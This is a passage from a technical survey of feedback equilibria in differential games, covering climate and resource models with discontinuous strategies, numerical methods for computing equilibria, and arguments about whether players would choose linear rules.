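| Equilibrium that stops at 1.0 trillion tonnes | 37 | 78% |
| Equilibrium that stops at 0.61 trillion tonnes | 42 | 89% |
| Full cooperation | 47 | 100% |

Moving from the linear equilibrium to the best one would gain each country about 16 trillion dollars in present value and close about three quarters of the gap to full cooperation.

The best equilibrium leaves the countries worse off than cooperation, even though it ends at a lower stock. Under cooperation, each country would emit about 0.8 billion tonnes a year today and gradually reduce this, so that the stock slowly approached 1.0 trillion tonnes. In the equilibria, each emits more than twice as much until the stock reaches the target, which would take about 60 years if the target were 1.0 trillion tonnes. A lower target shortens this wasteful phase, and at this discount rate that is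 worth more to the countries than the extra carbon they could emit under a higher target.

Jaakkola and Wagener conclude that an agreement to cut emissions radically once the stock reaches a stated level may work better than one to reduce them gradually. Under the abrupt rule, once the stock reaches that level, countries no longer expect others to offset their extra emissions. Like Dockner and Van Long, they see climate negotiations as a way to coordinate on a good equilibrium.

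### No rule is best from every stock

From any starting stock between 0.61 and 3.45 trillion tonnes, the best equilibrium keeps the stock where it is. Cooperating countries would do the same at 1.0 trillion tonnes, so the best equilibrium achieves 100% there, but at 2 trillion tonnes they would let the stock fall.

No single rule can hold the stock constant at every level in this range, because setting emissions equal to natural removal does not satisfy the differential equation. No equilibrium is therefore best from every starting stock. But Schumacher, Reddy and Engwerda (2022) proved in *Jump Equilibria in Public-Good Differential Games with a Single State Variable* that some equilibria come arbitrarily close to the best attainable payoff from all starting stocks at once. Jaakkola and Wagener explain that coming closer requires more and more jumps, which keep the rule near natural removal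 throughout the range.

Schumacher and colleagues also show that as the discount rate goes to zero, the countries' payoffs converge to those of full cooperation, although their strategies do not. In the limit, the countries can use a rule with a single jump, at the cooperative stock. If the stock starts below that level, it gets there in finite time and emissions drop abruptly. If it starts above, its distance from that level shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, much more slowly than the exponential approach under a linear rule. Without discounting, the path to the steady state doesn't affect the average payoff.

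Their method starts from a sufficient condition for a rule with jumps to be an equilibrium, so it can confirm a candidate but cannot rule out other equilibria. Jaakkola and Wagener's conditions are also necessary, which they needed to prove that the linear equilibrium is the worst in its class.

### An earlier case with one jump

Discontinuous equilibria that come close to efficiency appeared earlier in work on renewable resources. Sorger (1998), in *Markov-perfect Nash equilibria in a class of resource games*, studied identical players who harvest a common stock, such as fish. The stock is beneficial, so the danger is that it becomes too small. If the stock is productive enough, the game has a continuum of equilibria. In each one, the harvesting strategy jumps once, at the stock level that cooperating players would maintain.

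Above the efficient stock, everyone harvests at full capacity. Once the stock reaches the efficient level, the harvest drops to slightly more than natural growth, so the stock keeps falling, but very slowly. Players can choose an equilibrium in which it stays near the efficient level for as long as they like, though it eventually declines to a lower steady state. The 1998 article proves that such equilibria approximate the efficient solution in both payoffs and stock.

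The working-paper version of Sorger (1996) gives an example with three players. The stock grows at the rate $x(1-x)$, the benefit of a harvest $c$ is $\sqrt c$, the discount rate is 0.1 and each player can harvest at most 0.5. The efficient stock is 0.45, but the stock ends below 0.35 in every equilibrium with a jump. The same game also has an equilibrium in which everyone harvests at full capacity until nothing is left, so a failure to coordinate can destroy a resource that the same players could have preserved for a very long time.

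Sorger's equilibria only slow the decline at the efficient stock, whereas the good equilibria of the climate game stop the stock from changing. Sorger also excluded combinations of rules that leave the path undefined, and asked whether the resource game had more equilibria. Jaakkola and Wagener answer the corresponding question for symmetric equilibria of the pollution game, but not for the resource game.

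### Equilibria that trap the countries

The theorem about the linear equilibrium does not cover equilibria in which the value function jumps. In such an equilibrium, a small rise in the stock can make every country much worse off. This drop can persist only if no country can reverse the rise alone. Just above the jump, any four of the five countries must therefore emit at least as much as nature removes, so that the stock would not fall even if the fifth stopped emitting.

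At a stock of 4.5 trillion tonnes, for example, nature removes 4.5 billion tonnes a year. Just above that stock, each of the five countries would have to emit at least 1.125 billion tonnes a year, for a total of at least 5.6 billion. Just below it, they must together emit less than nature removes, so that the stock falls. Once the stock is above this level, no country can bring it back down alone, and because the others are emitting heavily anyway, each country's best reply is to do the same.

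Jaakkola and Wagener show that these jumps can occur only at stocks above the steady state of the linear equilibrium. An equilibrium with such a jump is better than the linear one when the starting stock is low, but can be worse when it is high. State-feedback strategies can therefore produce outcomes worse than the linear equilibrium, but only through a severe failure to coordinate at a stock far above today's.

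### Limits of the result

All the theorems concern a single state variable, which excludes features such as adjustment costs. These matter for a cut from 1.79 to 0.12 billion tonnes, which no real economy could make overnight, because power stations and factories last for decades and take time and money to replace. A model with adjustment costs would have to track each country's current emissions, so even two countries with no common stock would need two state variables. Jaakkola and Wagener see no reason why similar equilibria should not exist there, with jumps in the rate at which emissions change, but they have not proved it.

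The countries in the model are also identical and follow the same rule. Real countries differ in their emissions and in the damage they suffer, so an equilibrium that is better for the group might leave some of them worse off than the linear one. Even for identical countries, the theorems do not cover asymmetric equilibria, which can divide the burden very unevenly, as some linear equilibria do in the scalar games.

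Renegotiation is a more direct problem for the good equilibria. Suppose the stock has drifted to 0.65 trillion tonnes. Under the rule, the countries must now return to the linear equilibrium, but another equilibrium would keep the stock at 0.65. By the model's formulas, each country would gain about 22 trillion dollars if they all switched to it. If countries expect to make this switch, they have less to fear from an overshoot, so the threat of returning to the linear equilibrium does less to deter one. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that all their equilibria have this problem at some stock levels and leave a theory of renegotiation to later work.

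They have not proved what happens under random noise either. They expect noise to smooth the jumps, and conjecture that every one of their equilibria is the limit of equilibria in noisy games as the noise disappears. They conjecture this because they built the value functions from viscosity solutions, which mathematicians first introduced to describe such limits.

Even if the conjecture is correct, noise could undermine the good steady state. A random rise above 0.61 trillion tonnes starts the same upward drift as a deliberate one, whereas after a random fall the countries simply emit until the stock returns to the target. The stock would therefore probably drift upwards eventually, and the efficiency figures would overstate the gain because they assume that the stock stays at the target forever.

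## Computing equilibria when the linear form is dropped

Nobody has a general method for computing the nonlinear equilibria of LQ games, or the feedback equilibria of games that are not LQ. The existing methods give approximations around one path or one steady state, and their convergence proofs mostly assume a first guess near the solution. Much of the difficulty arises because a player's best action depends on how steeply the others' rules respond to the state. That slope depends on the curvature of their later rules, and the curvature depends on a still higher derivative. Linear rules end this chain because they have no curvature.

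### A system of equations without a general theory

A problem with one decision maker has a single HJB equation, which obeys a comparison principle, meaning that raising the costs in some states cannot lower the value in any state. Mathematicians use this principle to prove, in great generality, that viscosity solutions exist and are stable. The principle fails in a game because a player who faces higher costs changes its strategy, which may help or hurt the other players. Bressan and Priuli point out that no general existence or uniqueness theorem is known for the resulting systems of HJB equations.

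A short calculation shows what can go wrong over a finite horizon. Let $\dot x=u_1+u_2$, let each player pay $\tfrac12u_i^2$ plus a cost that depends on the state, and write $p_i$ for the slope of player $i$'s value function. Player $i$'s best action is $-p_i$. Now add a small ripple with wave number $k$ to the terminal costs. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have opposite signs, the players push the state in opposite directions, and some ripples grow by the factor

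$$e^{\,k\tau\sqrt{-p_1p_2}}$$

over a time $\tau$ before the end. With $p_1=1$, $p_2=-1$ and $k=100$, the ripple is 22,000 times larger only 0.1 time units before the end. Finer ripples grow faster still, so refining the grid of a numerical solver makes the result worse. In other words, the problem is ill-posed. If the two slopes have the same sign, these ripples do not grow. Bressan and Priuli report the same division from earlier work on one-state games: the equations are well-posed when both players want to move the state the same way and ill-posed when they do not.

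With several state variables, the slopes become vectors and a ripple can run in any direction. Unless the two players' vectors point in exactly the same direction, one player's cost rises and the other's falls along some direction. Ripples in that direction grow without limit, so the problem is usually ill-posed in higher dimensions.

### A tug-of-war with infinitely many equilibria

An infinite horizon removes the terminal costs and therefore this kind of instability, but then it is unclear what selects a solution. Bressan and Priuli give an example in which nothing selects one. The state again follows $\dot x=u_1+u_2$ and both players discount at rate 1. The running cost is $-x+\tfrac12u_1^2$ for player 1 and $x+\tfrac12u_2^2$ for player 2, so player 1 wants a large state and player 2 a small one. In the simplest equilibrium, $u_1=1$ and $u_2=-1$. These controls cancel, so the state never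 moves, yet each player incurs an effort cost of 0.5 per unit of time.

Differentiating the two HJB equations gives a system for the slopes:

$$\begin{aligned}(p_1+p_2)\,p_1'+p_1\,p_2'&=-1-p_1,\\ p_2\,p_1'+(p_1+p_2)\,p_2'&=\;\;\,1-p_2 .\end{aligned}$$

The determinant of the matrix that multiplies $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ is $p_1^2+p_1p_2+p_2^2$, which is positive unless both slopes are zero. One can therefore solve the system in both directions from almost any pair of slopes at $x=0$. The only remaining requirement is that the value functions grow no faster than linearly. The solutions near $(-1,1)$ are periodic in $x$, so they all satisfy it.

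The solution through $p_1=-\tfrac12$, $p_2=\tfrac12$ has stable rest points about 6.6 apart, where each player pulls with a force of only 0.5 and wastes 0.125. Around such a point, both rules fall as the state rises. If player 1 pulls harder, the state moves up and player 2 pulls back harder, which undoes part of the gain. Each player therefore has less reason to pull, and both are better off there than in the simple equilibrium. An unstable rest point lies halfway through each cycle, with forces of 1.18 and a waste of 0.70, and players who start there are worse off.

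This is an LQ game in the broad sense, since the dynamics are linear and the costs are linear in the state and quadratic in the actions. It has no bounds on states or actions, and its nonlinear equilibria are smooth and hold from every state, but they depend on an exact balance in the costs. If player 2's cost rises with slope 1.01 instead of 1, then by Bressan and Priuli's theorem only one solution meets the growth condition, even if small nonlinear terms are added to the costs. The equations of the changed game still have nearly periodic solutions on an interval of moderate length, so a program that works on such an interval would find many candidates even though only one solution meets the growth condition.

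### An isolated equilibrium that best replies cannot find

Other games have a linear equilibrium with no smooth solution nearby. Bressan and Wang (2012), in *On the Stability of the Best Reply Map for Noncooperative Differential Games*, analyse the game

$$\dot x=-x+u_1+u_2,\qquad \text{payoff of player } i:\ \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\left[a_ix-\tfrac12u_i^2\right]dt .$$

An extra unit of the state is worth $a_i/2$ to player $i$, so the constant rules $u_i=a_i/2$ form an equilibrium. With $a_1=1$ and $a_2=2$, the players use 0.5 and 1, and the state approaches 1.5. The determinant along this solution is $(1.5-x)^2-0.5$, which is zero at $x=0.79$ and $x=2.21$. A solution can pass smoothly through a zero of the determinant only at special values of the slopes, so the two zeros provide the two conditions that were missing in the tug-of-war, and only the constant rules meet both.

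The same distinction determines whether Bressan and Nguyen find one equilibrium or infinitely many. Small nonlinear terms do not change which case applies. This partly justifies using an LQ model as an approximation, but only with one state variable and an infinite horizon.

A unique equilibrium can still be hard to compute. Suppose the players repeatedly replace their rules with best replies. If player 2 starts from a linear rule with slope $k$ (below 2), player 1's best reply is the constant $1/(2-k)$, and player 2's best reply to any constant is 1, so linear errors vanish within a few rounds.

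Now give player 1's rule a narrow bump of height $h$ at a state $1.5+r$. There the state is falling towards 1.5 at speed $r$. Two nearby paths that start in the bump fall more slowly than they do below it, so the distance between them stretches by a factor of about $1+h/r$ on the way out. An extra unit of the state is then worth that much more to player 2, whose best reply has a bump of height $h/r$. Player 1's reply to this has a bump of height

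$$\frac{a_1a_2}{4r^2}\,h=\frac{0.5}{r^2}\,h .$$

At $r=0.1$ the bump grows fiftyfold every two rounds. A bump of 0.0001 becomes 0.005 after two rounds and about 0.25 after four, when the approximation starts to become inaccurate. Bressan and Wang prove that the rules do not converge to the equilibrium, however small and smooth the first bump is.

The procedure finds the equilibrium almost at once when it is restricted to linear rules, but without that restriction it amplifies rounding and approximation errors near the steady state. This matters for any program that represents strategies flexibly, such as with splines or neural networks.

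### Why a Taylor expansion does not close

In ordinary control, economists often compute a rule by expanding it around the steady state. The pollution game shows why this fails with several players. Take $\rho=\delta=1$ and write

$$\phi(x)=a_0+a_1(x-\bar x)+a_2(x-\bar x)^2+a_3(x-\bar x)^3+\dots$$

For a single country, the strategy satisfies $(\phi-x)\phi'=2(\phi-1)+x$, and expanding it around the steady state $\bar x$ gives one equation for each unknown. At the steady state $\phi=\bar x$, so the left side is zero and $\bar x=2/3$. Matching the first-order terms gives $a_1^2-3a_1-1=0$, where $a_1$ is the slope of the strategy at the steady state. The only stable root is −0.303, and all higher coefficients are then zero.

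For two countries the equation is $(3\phi-1-x)\phi'=2(\phi-1)+x$, and the steady state requires $a_0=\bar x/2$. Matching powers now gives

$$\begin{aligned}\left(\tfrac12\bar x-1\right)a_1&=2(\bar x-1),\\ (\bar x-2)\,a_2&=1+3a_1-3a_1^2,\\ 3\left(\tfrac12\bar x-1\right)a_3&=a_2\,(4-9a_1).\end{aligned}$$

The first equation contains two unknowns, $\bar x$ and $a_1$. Each later equation adds one more unknown, so however far the expansion goes, it is always one equation short. Any steady state in the stable range can be completed:

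| Steady state | Slope $a_1$ | Curvature coefficient $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.364 | −1.54 |
| 1.000 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1.062 (linear rule) | −0.264 | 0 |

The extra unknown arises because the condition for a country's emissions level includes the other country's slope. The country's own slope drops out because a small change in an action that is already optimal has no first-order effect on its payoff. With only one country, there is no other slope to add an unknown, so the chain does not start.

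A programmer may close the system by setting the first omitted coefficient to zero. Setting $a_2=0$ gives the linear equilibrium, which happens to be exact. Keeping $a_2$ and setting $a_3=0$ gives the linear solution again, along with a second stable solution that has $a_1=4/9$ and a steady state of 0.875. Nothing in the game distinguishes that stock, which results only from where the expansion stops. Requiring a rule to work at every stock does select a solution here, because the kinked linear rule is the only continuous symmetric rule that does. But this depends on stocks far from the steady state, and derivatives at the steady state contain no information about it.

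### Repeated LQ approximation

Most practical methods for games that are not LQ compute a solution around one path instead of over the whole state space. In repeated LQ approximation, also called iLQGames, the user supplies differentiable dynamics and costs, an initial state, a finite horizon and a first guess for every player's actions. The program simulates the path that follows from the guess, approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic around it, and solves the coupled Riccati equations of the resulting game. It then simulates the new rules to get the next path, and repeats these steps until the path stops changing. The output is a path and, for each date, a rule of the form constant plus gain times deviation from the path. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) builds on this method to infer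 drivers' objectives from incomplete observations of their cars.

The scalar game with a terminal cost of $x^4$ illustrates both the speed and the limits. With one decision left and $x=1$, the next state must solve $y+4y^3=3$. Starting from no action, the successive approximations to $y$ are 3, 2.01, 1.37, 1.00, 0.85, 0.818 and 0.817, which is correct to three digits. Around this solution the program returns the rule

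$$u_i=-1.09-1.33\,(x-1).$$

At $x=0.1$ this rule gives an action of +0.11, whereas the equilibrium action is −0.03. The approximate rule pushes the state the wrong way.

Even on the path itself, the method does not compute a feedback equilibrium exactly, because an LQ approximation treats each later rule as a straight line. This causes no error in the actions when one or two decisions remain. When three remain, the first action depends on the slope of the opponent's second rule, which depends on the curvature of its third, and the approximation omits that curvature. In the quartic game with three decisions, starting from a state of about 5.1, the omission changes the first action by less than 0.1%. The error need not be this small where rules bend sharply, as they do near the jumps of the climate game, and the approximation does not exist at the jump itself.

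### Newton's method and differential dynamic programming

*Newton's Method and Differential Dynamic Programming for Unconstrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (Di and Lamperski, 2019) adds the second derivatives of the dynamics. Both methods again require a finite horizon, smooth dynamics and costs, and an initial guess for the actions. Newton's method solves a quadratic approximation of the whole game around the current path. Differential dynamic programming works backwards, making a new quadratic approximation of each player's value function at every stage. Both methods then simulate the game forwards with the new rules and repeat. Their computation grows in proportion to the number of stages, whereas that of a solver that ignores the time structure grows with the cube of that number.

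The paper states that both methods converge quadratically to an open-loop equilibrium from a good enough start, roughly doubling the number of correct digits with each iteration. It also describes the resulting rules as approximate feedback equilibria near the path. But the proof equates the Newton step for the open-loop conditions with the solution of a backward recursion, and the two differ when there are several objectives. In the LQ game $x_{t+1}=3x_t+u_1+u_2$ with two decisions left and $x=1$, each player's first action in the open-loop equilibrium is $-4/3$. The backward recursion reduces to the coupled Riccati equations and returns $-9/7$ after one pass. The resulting actions are not an open-loop equilibrium, because a player could still gain by changing its first action while all later actions stayed fixed.

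In this example the recursion gives the exact feedback equilibrium, which is the more useful answer for many purposes, but the convergence theorem does not cover it. For games that are not LQ, the recursion also has the error introduced by straight-line rules.

Convergence from a distant start is a separate problem. Di and Lamperski found that they had to damp the steps to keep the iterations stable. In one test, an owner and a dog move along a line for ten steps with different goals. After 300 iterations from the same start, the two methods produced different paths. They attribute the difference to constant damping and a start far from equilibrium. They also note that in a game with several equilibria, the start can determine which one the program finds.

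### Collocation over a region

Collocation seeks a rule for each player that covers a whole region of states. The user chooses a family of functions, such as polynomials of a given degree, and as many points as the family has coefficients. The program then adjusts the coefficients, usually by Newton's method, until the HJB equations hold at those points. This gives an approximate value function for each player, from which the rules follow. The user can check the approximation by evaluating the residual, which is the amount by which the equations fail, between the points.

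Collocation, which requires the HJB equation to hold at chosen points, works well for one decision maker because the right solution is isolated. In the two-country pollution game with $\rho=\delta=1$, it picks one solution from a continuum, and the choice depends on the points. Suppose the value function is a cubic polynomial and the HJB equation must hold at four stocks spaced 0.06 apart. The linear equilibrium always solves these equations, but they also have a nonlinear solution. The steady state of the nonlinear solution is 0.875 if the four stocks are centred on 0.875, but about 0.945 if they are centred on 0.870. In the second case the HJB residual stays below 0.0001 everywhere between the lowest and highest of the four stocks, so the solution would pass the usual accuracy check.

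Functions can satisfy the HJB equations exactly without being the value functions of an equilibrium, so a small residual is not evidence of one. Bressan and Priuli give the example of a game with $\dot x=u_1+u_2$ in which each player's cost depends only on its own effort. Zero effort is optimal and gives zero cost. Yet $V_1=-\tfrac12x^2$ and $V_2=0$ satisfy both HJB equations at every state, although no cost in this game can be negative. Only the growth condition rules this solution out, and a computation on a bounded region cannot test that condition. A user therefore has to simulate the rules, compare the resulting costs with the computed value functions, and solve each player's control problem against the others' rules, including deviations that leave the region.

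### Approximate equilibria from matrix inequalities

One can instead keep linear rules and accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can lower its cost by more than a stated tolerance. In the scalar game with $a=3$, suppose both players use a gain of −1.2 over an infinite horizon. Each player's cost is then $3.81\,x^2$, and the best reply would lower it to $3.52\,x^2$, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of $0.29\,x^2$.

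In continuous time such bounds take the form of matrix inequalities. If the state follows $\dot x=A_cx$ under stabilising gains, any symmetric matrix $P$ with

$$A_c^\top P+PA_c+Q^i+K^{i\top}R^iK^i\preceq0$$

gives an upper bound $x^\top Px$ on player $i$'s cost. The sign $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. With equality, the bound is the exact cost.

Cappello and Mylvaganam (2021), in *Approximate Nash equilibrium solutions of linear quadratic differential games*, define three notions of approximate feedback equilibrium and characterise each by inequalities that are quadratic in the unknowns. They rewrite these first as bilinear problems and then as optimisation problems in which a matrix must have a limited rank. Standard solvers can handle everything except the rank limit, which makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may fail to find a solution that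 exists. If it finds one, the inequalities certify the result. The method could be useful for games with several state variables, where exact linear equilibria are hard to find, but it does not search for nonlinear ones.

### Policy search

Policy search represents each player's rule by a neural network and improves it by trial and error in simulation. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, combine this with repeated LQ approximation, because plain gradient methods can cycle even in LQ games. Their program needs a differentiable model of the dynamics and costs. It simulates the current networks, builds an LQ game around the next 10 or 20 steps, solves that game once, and uses the first action of its equilibrium as a guide. It then adds a penalty to each player's cost, $w$ times the squared distance between the network's action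 and the guide, and takes gradient steps on the rules and the value functions. The user can reduce the weight $w$ over time. The trained networks give an action for every state, but one can trust them only around states that occurred in training.

The guarantee covers LQ games with linear rules. If $w$ is large enough, gradient descent converges to an equilibrium of the penalised game from any starting point close to it. That equilibrium lies near a mixture of the guide and an equilibrium of the original game, so a large $w$ stabilises learning but biases the result toward the guide. In an LQ test where unguided learning cycled, a weight of 0.001 was enough to stop the cycles.

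Guidance also affects which equilibrium the players learn. In the game with $a=3$, gradient descent normally moves away from the symmetric equilibrium. If the guide is exactly that equilibrium, the penalty makes it attracting once $w$ exceeds about 0.25 and introduces no bias. If the guide is one of the lopsided equilibria, gradient descent goes to that one instead. A guide computed from LQ approximations will tend to lead players to the equilibria that such approximations can find, so the method is poorly suited to discovering whether a game has better equilibria of another shape.

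For nonlinear games the evidence is experimental. Li, Qu and colleagues tested three cars merging into one lane and a simplified basketball formation with six players and 24 state variables. The guided networks reached higher total rewards sooner than four other learning methods. Once trained, a network needed about 0.0016 seconds per decision, which is useful for a robot that has to act immediately. iLQGames needed 0.05 seconds in the car problem and 0.64 seconds in the basketball problem.

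However, players may achieve a high total reward while one of them could still gain by deviating, so total reward does not test for equilibrium. One could instead hold five networks fixed and train the sixth further. Any improvement in the sixth player's reward would be a lower bound on how much that player could gain by deviating, but a failure to improve would prove little. The 2026 convergence proofs for policy iteration in LQ and jump-diffusion games give firmer results, but they too depend on a suitable starting point.

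### Games with finitely many states

A natural response is to replace the continuous state with a grid, so that the game has finitely many states. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that if the players also have finitely many actions and discount the future, such a game has a stationary equilibrium, in which each player's (possibly random) choice depends only on the current state. There is no such guarantee for general games with continuous states.

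The relevant complexity class for computing an equilibrium is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. It is defined by a search problem on an enormous directed graph in which each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow. A short program computes the neighbours of any node, and we are given one node where a path starts. Every path must end somewhere, so another endpoint exists, and the task is to find one. Following the path works but may take a number of steps exponential in the length of the program. PPAD contains every search problem that can be efficiently translated into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

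Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game between two players is PPAD-hard. Finding a stationary equilibrium is therefore also PPAD-hard, because when players repeat a game with a single state forever, its stationary equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the one-shot game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang showed in 2022 that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when two players take turns rather than moving simultaneously and only a fixed, rough accuracy is required. These results are reductions and assume nothing about exact running times.

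Equilibria are easy to compute when players take turns and the game has a fixed last date. One works backwards from that date, and in each state only one player has to choose its best action. A discounted game that lasts forever is close to a long finite one: with a discount factor of 0.9, everything after period 100 has a weight below 0.00003. Finding date-dependent rules that are almost an equilibrium therefore takes little computation. It is hard to find rules that are the same at every date, just as LQ games become difficult without a last stage.

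The hardness results concern the worst case over all finite games. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, they rule out a fast general solver that puts any game on a grid and always finds a stationary equilibrium. They do not show that the nonlinear equilibria of a particular LQ game are hard to compute, since a scalar LQ game has only a few coefficients in which to encode a hard search problem. Grid size is a separate obstacle, because a game with 12 state variables and 100 points per variable has $10^{24}$ states.

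### How far the one-state symmetric case goes

The symmetric pollution game is an exception because its HJB equations reduce to one ordinary differential equation, whose solutions a computer can trace in a fraction of a second. In all but special cases, Jaakkola and Wagener's conditions then determine whether the pieces form an equilibrium at every stock.

The exception requires one state variable, continuous time, an infinite horizon, no noise, and identical players who use the same rule. The payoffs and rules must also satisfy the conditions in Jaakkola and Wagener's theorems.

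If the players differ, their equations are linked, as in the tug-of-war. One can still trace solutions numerically, but the search has one free constant per player, and the equations can break down where the determinant is zero. Noise adds the second derivative of the value function, so the equation for the rule becomes second-order, with two free constants. In discrete time there is no differential equation to trace.

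Adding a second state variable changes the problem most. If identical countries share both stocks and use the same rule, their HJB equations still reduce to one, but it is a partial differential equation. Singling out a solution requires specifying the rule along a whole curve of states instead of at one stock, so the unknown is a function instead of a constant. No one has yet described which choices of this function lead to an equilibrium that holds everywhere. A climate model that tracks both temperature and carbon falls into this case.

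## Reasons to expect linear play, and what experiments show

The linear equilibrium is a well-founded prediction when the players know the date by which the game must end and the final costs are quadratic. If the game has no final date, theory gives no general reason for players to prefer the linear equilibrium to the nonlinear ones. In a laboratory game of this kind, about a fifth of the play ended at the steady state of the linear equilibrium, but people's decisions along the way differed significantly from the equilibrium rules.

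### Arguments for the linear equilibrium

A linear rule covers every state, with a kink where an action reaches its bound, whereas many nonlinear solutions stop somewhere. But some smooth nonlinear rules in the pollution game cover every stock too, at least for patient countries and serious damage, and so do the rules with jumps in the climate game. Rowat, who insisted on the requirement, saw in the absence of further constraints "no reason to find these singular solutions more appealing than other ones". (The singular solutions are the straight lines, one of which is the linear equilibrium.)

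A second argument for linear play starts from finite-horizon games. *Selection of a Markov perfect Nash equilibrium* (de Frutos and Martín-Herrán, 2018) reviews two versions of it. Driskill proposed in 1997 to choose the equilibrium that finite-horizon play approaches as the horizon lengthens. Cartigny and Michel proved in 2003 that, in an LQ game with one state variable, the finite-horizon equilibria converge to a single equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game, and that its strategies are linear.

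This is a good argument for players who face a last date, but it depends on what they expect to happen then. If the terminal payoff in the pollution game equals the value function of a nonlinear equilibrium, following the nonlinear rule until the last date is an equilibrium for every horizon, so the limit is also nonlinear. Even among linear equilibria, the terminal costs can determine which one the recursion reaches. The last date must also have a known upper limit. If the game can stop at any moment with the same probability, and nothing follows, the risk of stopping is equivalent to extra discounting. The players are still in an infinite-horizon game, which may have nonlinear equilibria.

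Simplicity is another reason to expect linear rules, since a player needs only a gain and a constant, but some nonlinear rules, such as "harvest nothing until the stock has recovered", are at least as simple. Nkuiya and Plantinga (2021), in *Strategic pollution control under free trade*, point out that governments already use nonlinear taxes on energy. Those taxes vary with each customer's energy use, though, so they are weak evidence that governments would follow rules that are nonlinear in the pollution stock.

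Finally, players can compute a linear equilibrium separately, whereas the good equilibria in the climate game of Jaakkola and Wagener require them to agree on the stock at which everyone cuts emissions. A misunderstanding about that threshold could leave them much worse off. But separate calculations will agree only if everyone has already decided to look for a linear equilibrium and only one exists. In the scalar game with three linear equilibria, the players would still have to settle who exerts most of the effort.

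Players who can talk have little apparent reason to choose the linear equilibrium when another is better for all of them. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán note that most applied work assumes the players agree on the best equilibrium, an agreement that would need no outside enforcement. They also cite an objection from a 2012 textbook by Haurie and colleagues that the model omits these negotiations, and that including them would presumably change all the strategies. One example is renegotiation after an overshoot in the climate game.

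The linear equilibrium can also be fragile. Benchekroun, Gaudet and Lohoues (2014) studied firms that harvest a common resource and sell in the same market. If the firms have identical costs, there is an equilibrium in which each firm's harvest is linear in the stock up to a threshold and constant above it. If their costs differ even slightly, no equilibrium of this form exists.

### Selection without communication

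To find out what countries would do if they could not talk, de Frutos and Martín-Herrán turn the choice of equilibrium into a game of its own. They use the pollution game of Dockner and Van Long with two identical countries, and consider only rules that cover every stock. They assume that

$$\gamma>(\delta+\rho)(\delta+2\rho),$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on damage, $\delta$ the rate of natural removal and $\rho$ the discount rate. This is Rowat's condition for a continuum of nonlinear equilibria, in a simpler form that holds when the ideal stock is zero.

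The equilibrium conditions are differential equations, so both countries' emissions at the starting stock $x_0$ determine the rest of their rules. In what the paper calls the reduced game, each country $i$ independently picks its initial emissions $e_i$. These choices determine a pair of rules, possibly asymmetric, that the countries then follow forever.

In the paper's numerical example, a country would emit $\beta=0.5$ if pollution did no harm, and the other parameters are $\gamma=1$, $\delta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.1$. Each country can choose any initial rate between two symmetric equilibrium rules. The upper one is the piecewise linear rule that Rowat discovered, which here is

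$$\phi(x)=\min\{\,0.053+0.789x,\;\;0.274-0.422x\,\}$$

until emissions reach zero. The lower one is the nonlinear rule that starts from zero emissions at a stock of zero. Their steady states are 0.41 and 0.32, compared with 0.14 under full cooperation.

The HJB equation gives country $i$'s payoff directly from the initial rates:

$$\rho V_i=e_i\left(\beta-\tfrac12e_i\right)-\tfrac12\gamma x_0^2+(e_i-\beta)(e_1+e_2-\delta x_0).$$

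Differentiating with respect to the country's own choice leaves

$$\rho\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial e_i}=e_1+e_2-\delta x_0 ,$$

which is the rate at which the stock is about to change. A country therefore wants the highest initial rate if the stock is rising and the lowest if it is falling. The reason is that $e_i-\beta$ is the value to country $i$ of one more unit of stock. A higher initial rate selects an equilibrium in which extra pollution hurts that country less, and this is an advantage only if more pollution is coming.

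The other country's choice has the opposite effect. Raising $e_2$ always lowers country 1's payoff, because $e_1$ is below $\beta$. From a starting stock of 0.1, the formula gives a prisoner's dilemma:

| Initial emissions of country 1 | Initial emissions of country 2 | Payoff of country 1 | Payoff of country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
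| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If the starting stock is at most 0.32, the stock is rising for every permitted pair of choices, so both countries choose the highest rate and play the piecewise linear equilibrium. This is the worst symmetric outcome within the permitted range. The ordinary linear rule is slightly worse still at stocks below 0.18, but there it lies outside that range. If the starting stock is above 0.41, both countries choose the lowest rate, which selects the best of these equilibria. The theorem does not cover the stocks in between. At a stock of 0.36, for example, the payoff formula gives the reduced game one equilibrium in which both countries choose the highest rate and another in which both choose the lowest, so they again face a coordination problem.

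De Frutos and Martín-Herrán conclude that, at low starting stocks, countries would have an incentive to break a non-binding agreement on the best nonlinear rule. This is consistent with the rule being an equilibrium because a country's choice in the reduced game also changes its neighbour's rule. If country 1 kept the rule for initial rates of 0.06 and 0.06, country 2 could get at most −0.08. Country 2 gets −0.04 only because country 1 switches to the rule for 0.06 and 0.10.

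Country 1 therefore has to learn its neighbour's choice and replace its entire rule with the matching one, which takes a lot of coordination for countries that cannot communicate. The result is better read as showing how countries might compete over which equilibrium to play than as a reason to break an agreement once both have adopted its rules.

### Stability of the stock in resource duopolies

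Another possible reason to prefer the linear equilibrium would be that the nonlinear ones are unstable. Lambertini and Mantovani (2016) examined this in *On the (in)stability of nonlinear feedback solutions in a dynamic duopoly*, for two firms that harvest a renewable resource and sell in the same market. The stock $S$ grows at the rate $kS$ minus the total harvest, and the price falls as the firms sell more. Fujiwara had earlier singled out the nonlinear rule whose graph is tangent to the line of steady states.

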